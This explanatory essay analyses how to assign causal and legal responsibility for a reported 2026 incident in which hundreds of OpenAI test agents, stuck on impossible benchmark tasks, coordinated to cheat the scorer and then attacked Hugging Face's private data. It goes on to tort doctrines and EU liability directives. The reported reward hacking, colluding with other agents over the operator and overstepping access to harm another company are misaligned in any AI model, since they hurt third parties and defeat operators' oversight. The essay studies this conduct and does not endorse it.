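In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

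OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test contained a mistake. Its creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions demand. About 1,200 agents ended up communicating on a shared message board, where they looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

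### Testing the candidates

*The agent that founded the board* set it up late on 8 July to ask for help with an impossible task. Its message was very probably not a but-for cause of a group forming, because other agents would very probably have found each other without it. Agents in the same experiments had already been using another board for about five hours. OpenAI also says that it had wiped an earlier one on 6 July, and several of its researchers told the investigators that its models had tended to create such boards since at least May.

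The modified Halpern-Pearl definition could still count the message as a cause. If we hold fixed that the earlier board attracted few agents, the large group would not have formed without the message. The founding agent also has a stronger link to the choice of victim, because Wijk and colleagues believe that it prompted the first efforts to get into Hugging Face's private data. We don't know whether another agent would have had the same idea.

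*The coordinator* was an agent with the same task as the founding agent but much more of its budget left. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. These figures measure how busy it was, not how much its assignments mattered, since a single one could have been decisive or hundreds could have been redundant. Its share had also fallen to about 5% by 11 July, the day the attack escalated, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that it was not a primary coordinator of the attack.

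*The agents that made the breakthroughs* have a better claim to being causes of the harm. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to reach data it should not have been able to access, another confirmed it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. The first agent's discovery is plausibly a but-for cause of the attack escalating that morning, but it may not be a but-for cause of an attack happening at all, because so many other agents were searching.

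*An ordinary participant* is in the same position as a robot in variant B. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. One refusal would have changed little. If any 100 agents could have managed the attack, as supposed earlier, each participant's degree of responsibility would be 1/601. But nobody knows the real threshold, and the agents' contributions differed far more than the crates did.

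*The impossible tasks* affected many agents at once. According to Wijk and colleagues, such tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. If every task had been solvable, most of the agents that gathered on the board would have lacked their main reason to do so. The mistake in the test is therefore a good candidate for a but-for cause of this attack. It can't fully explain the attack, because most impossible tasks don't lead to an attack on another company.

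A false belief about the scoring may have mattered as much. Many agents had an answer that would have passed, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI had never set up that check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted the answer and stopped.

*OpenAI's choices as operator* came before all of this. It ran the agents in very large numbers, gave some of them budgets that lasted for days, and used shared infrastructure that didn't isolate them. For one of the two models involved, it had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking so that it could test hacking. It had also paused some evaluations in early July because of earlier problems with agents' behaviour, then approved a restart on 7 July. A coordinated attack by 700 agents could not have happened with effective isolation, so the failure to isolate them is the clearest but-for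 cause. Whether OpenAI was at fault is a separate question that depends on what it knew and what precautions were reasonable.

One could also attribute the harm to the whole group. The agents shared an aim, divided up the work and had conventions for claiming or vetoing a task, so they partly fit List and Pettit's account of a group agent. But they also ignored each other's instructions, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead with a risky plan. Attributing the attack to the group describes it better than attributing it to any one member. However, most of the agents are no longer running, so a repair has to start with the conditions that brought them together.

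### What the investigators could not establish

The candidate that might matter most is the agents' training, which Wijk and colleagues did not examine. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and not part of their task, but joined in to help the other agents. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain this, but the investigators did not test that explanation.

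They couldn't test individual actions by replay either. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident and made unavailable even to its own researchers. Every statement above about what would have happened otherwise is therefore inferred from the record.

The record was also incomplete and partly unreliable. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the main week, and they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, suspect that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

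The reason the attack faded is also unclear. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, and by early that day the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all gone. Activity then dropped sharply. The drop doesn't establish that the coordinators had kept the attack going, because many other agents stopped with them and the attack had found nothing useful about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know why.

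### Paying without dividing the cause

Most of these uncertainties about individual agents matter less for compensation than they seem to, because all the agents ran on behalf of one company. Working out which agent did what would not change whom a victim could sue. The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies, and the law has several ways of dealing with it.

*Joint and several liability* lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one liable party, who can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose three companies' robots cause a loss of €90,000 in variant A. If all three companies are liable and two are bankrupt, the third pays the full €90,000. The victim does not have to divide the harm among the companies, but a court must first find each company liable, which normally includes finding that it was a cause.

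In variant B, the obstacle is the earlier finding that no crate passes the but-for test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US injury law that courts often follow, includes almost the same case. Three people independently lean on a parked car and push it over the edge of a mountain, though any two would have been enough. The *Restatement* treats each of them as a factual cause, much as the NESS test does.

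Sometimes the law shifts the burden of proof instead. In *Summers v. Tice*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired it. The court held both men liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The same reasoning could apply if two companies' agents each carelessly sent a dangerous command and the log doesn't show which command a machine carried out. It is less attractive when there are a thousand agents and most of them did nothing wrong, because the operators of those agents would have to prove that their agents didn't cause the harm.

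*Proportional liability* makes each party pay according to the probability that it caused the harm, or how much it added to the risk. English judges adopted such a rule in 2006 in *Barker v. Corus*, for workers who had developed the cancer mesothelioma after breathing asbestos at several workplaces. Scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos was responsible. An employer that had created half of the risk paid half of the damages, and the worker lost the share of any employer that had gone bankrupt. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma within months.

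The two rules differ mainly in who bears the risk that a liable party can't pay. If AI agents have many small operators, the unpaid share could be a large part of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues propose that operators carry insurance, with premiums that rise with the risk, so that money is available even when responsibility for a collective decision is hard to establish.

### The European presumptions

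The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The injured person normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 eases that burden with presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

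- The court presumes a *defect* if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes the *causal link* if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is at least likely.

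Suppose safety rules require a robot to check a platform's load before placing a crate, and a robot without that check helps to bring a platform down on a worker. The worker could show that the robot did not meet the rules, and the court would then presume that it was defective. The court would also presume that the defect caused the injury, because such a defect tends to cause injuries from overloaded platforms. The worker would not need to explain how the robot's software works.

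The presumptions help less when everyone knows the facts and the dispute is over what counts as a cause. In variant B, the maker of one robot could try to rebut the presumed link by proving that the platform would have fallen even without that robot's crate. National courts would then have to decide whether that proof is enough. If they find several companies liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them under the directive.

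The directive has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so it covers no products as of early October 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, which has no such presumptions.

It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face even if it had already applied. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property that people use exclusively for their work. Also, most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

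The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have come closer. It covered claims based on fault, and businesses as well as individuals could have used it. Courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault led to an AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant broke a relevant duty of care and that the output caused the damage. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were unable to test this link between a developer's or operator's choices and a system's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Each country's own rules on proof therefore still govern claims based on fault.
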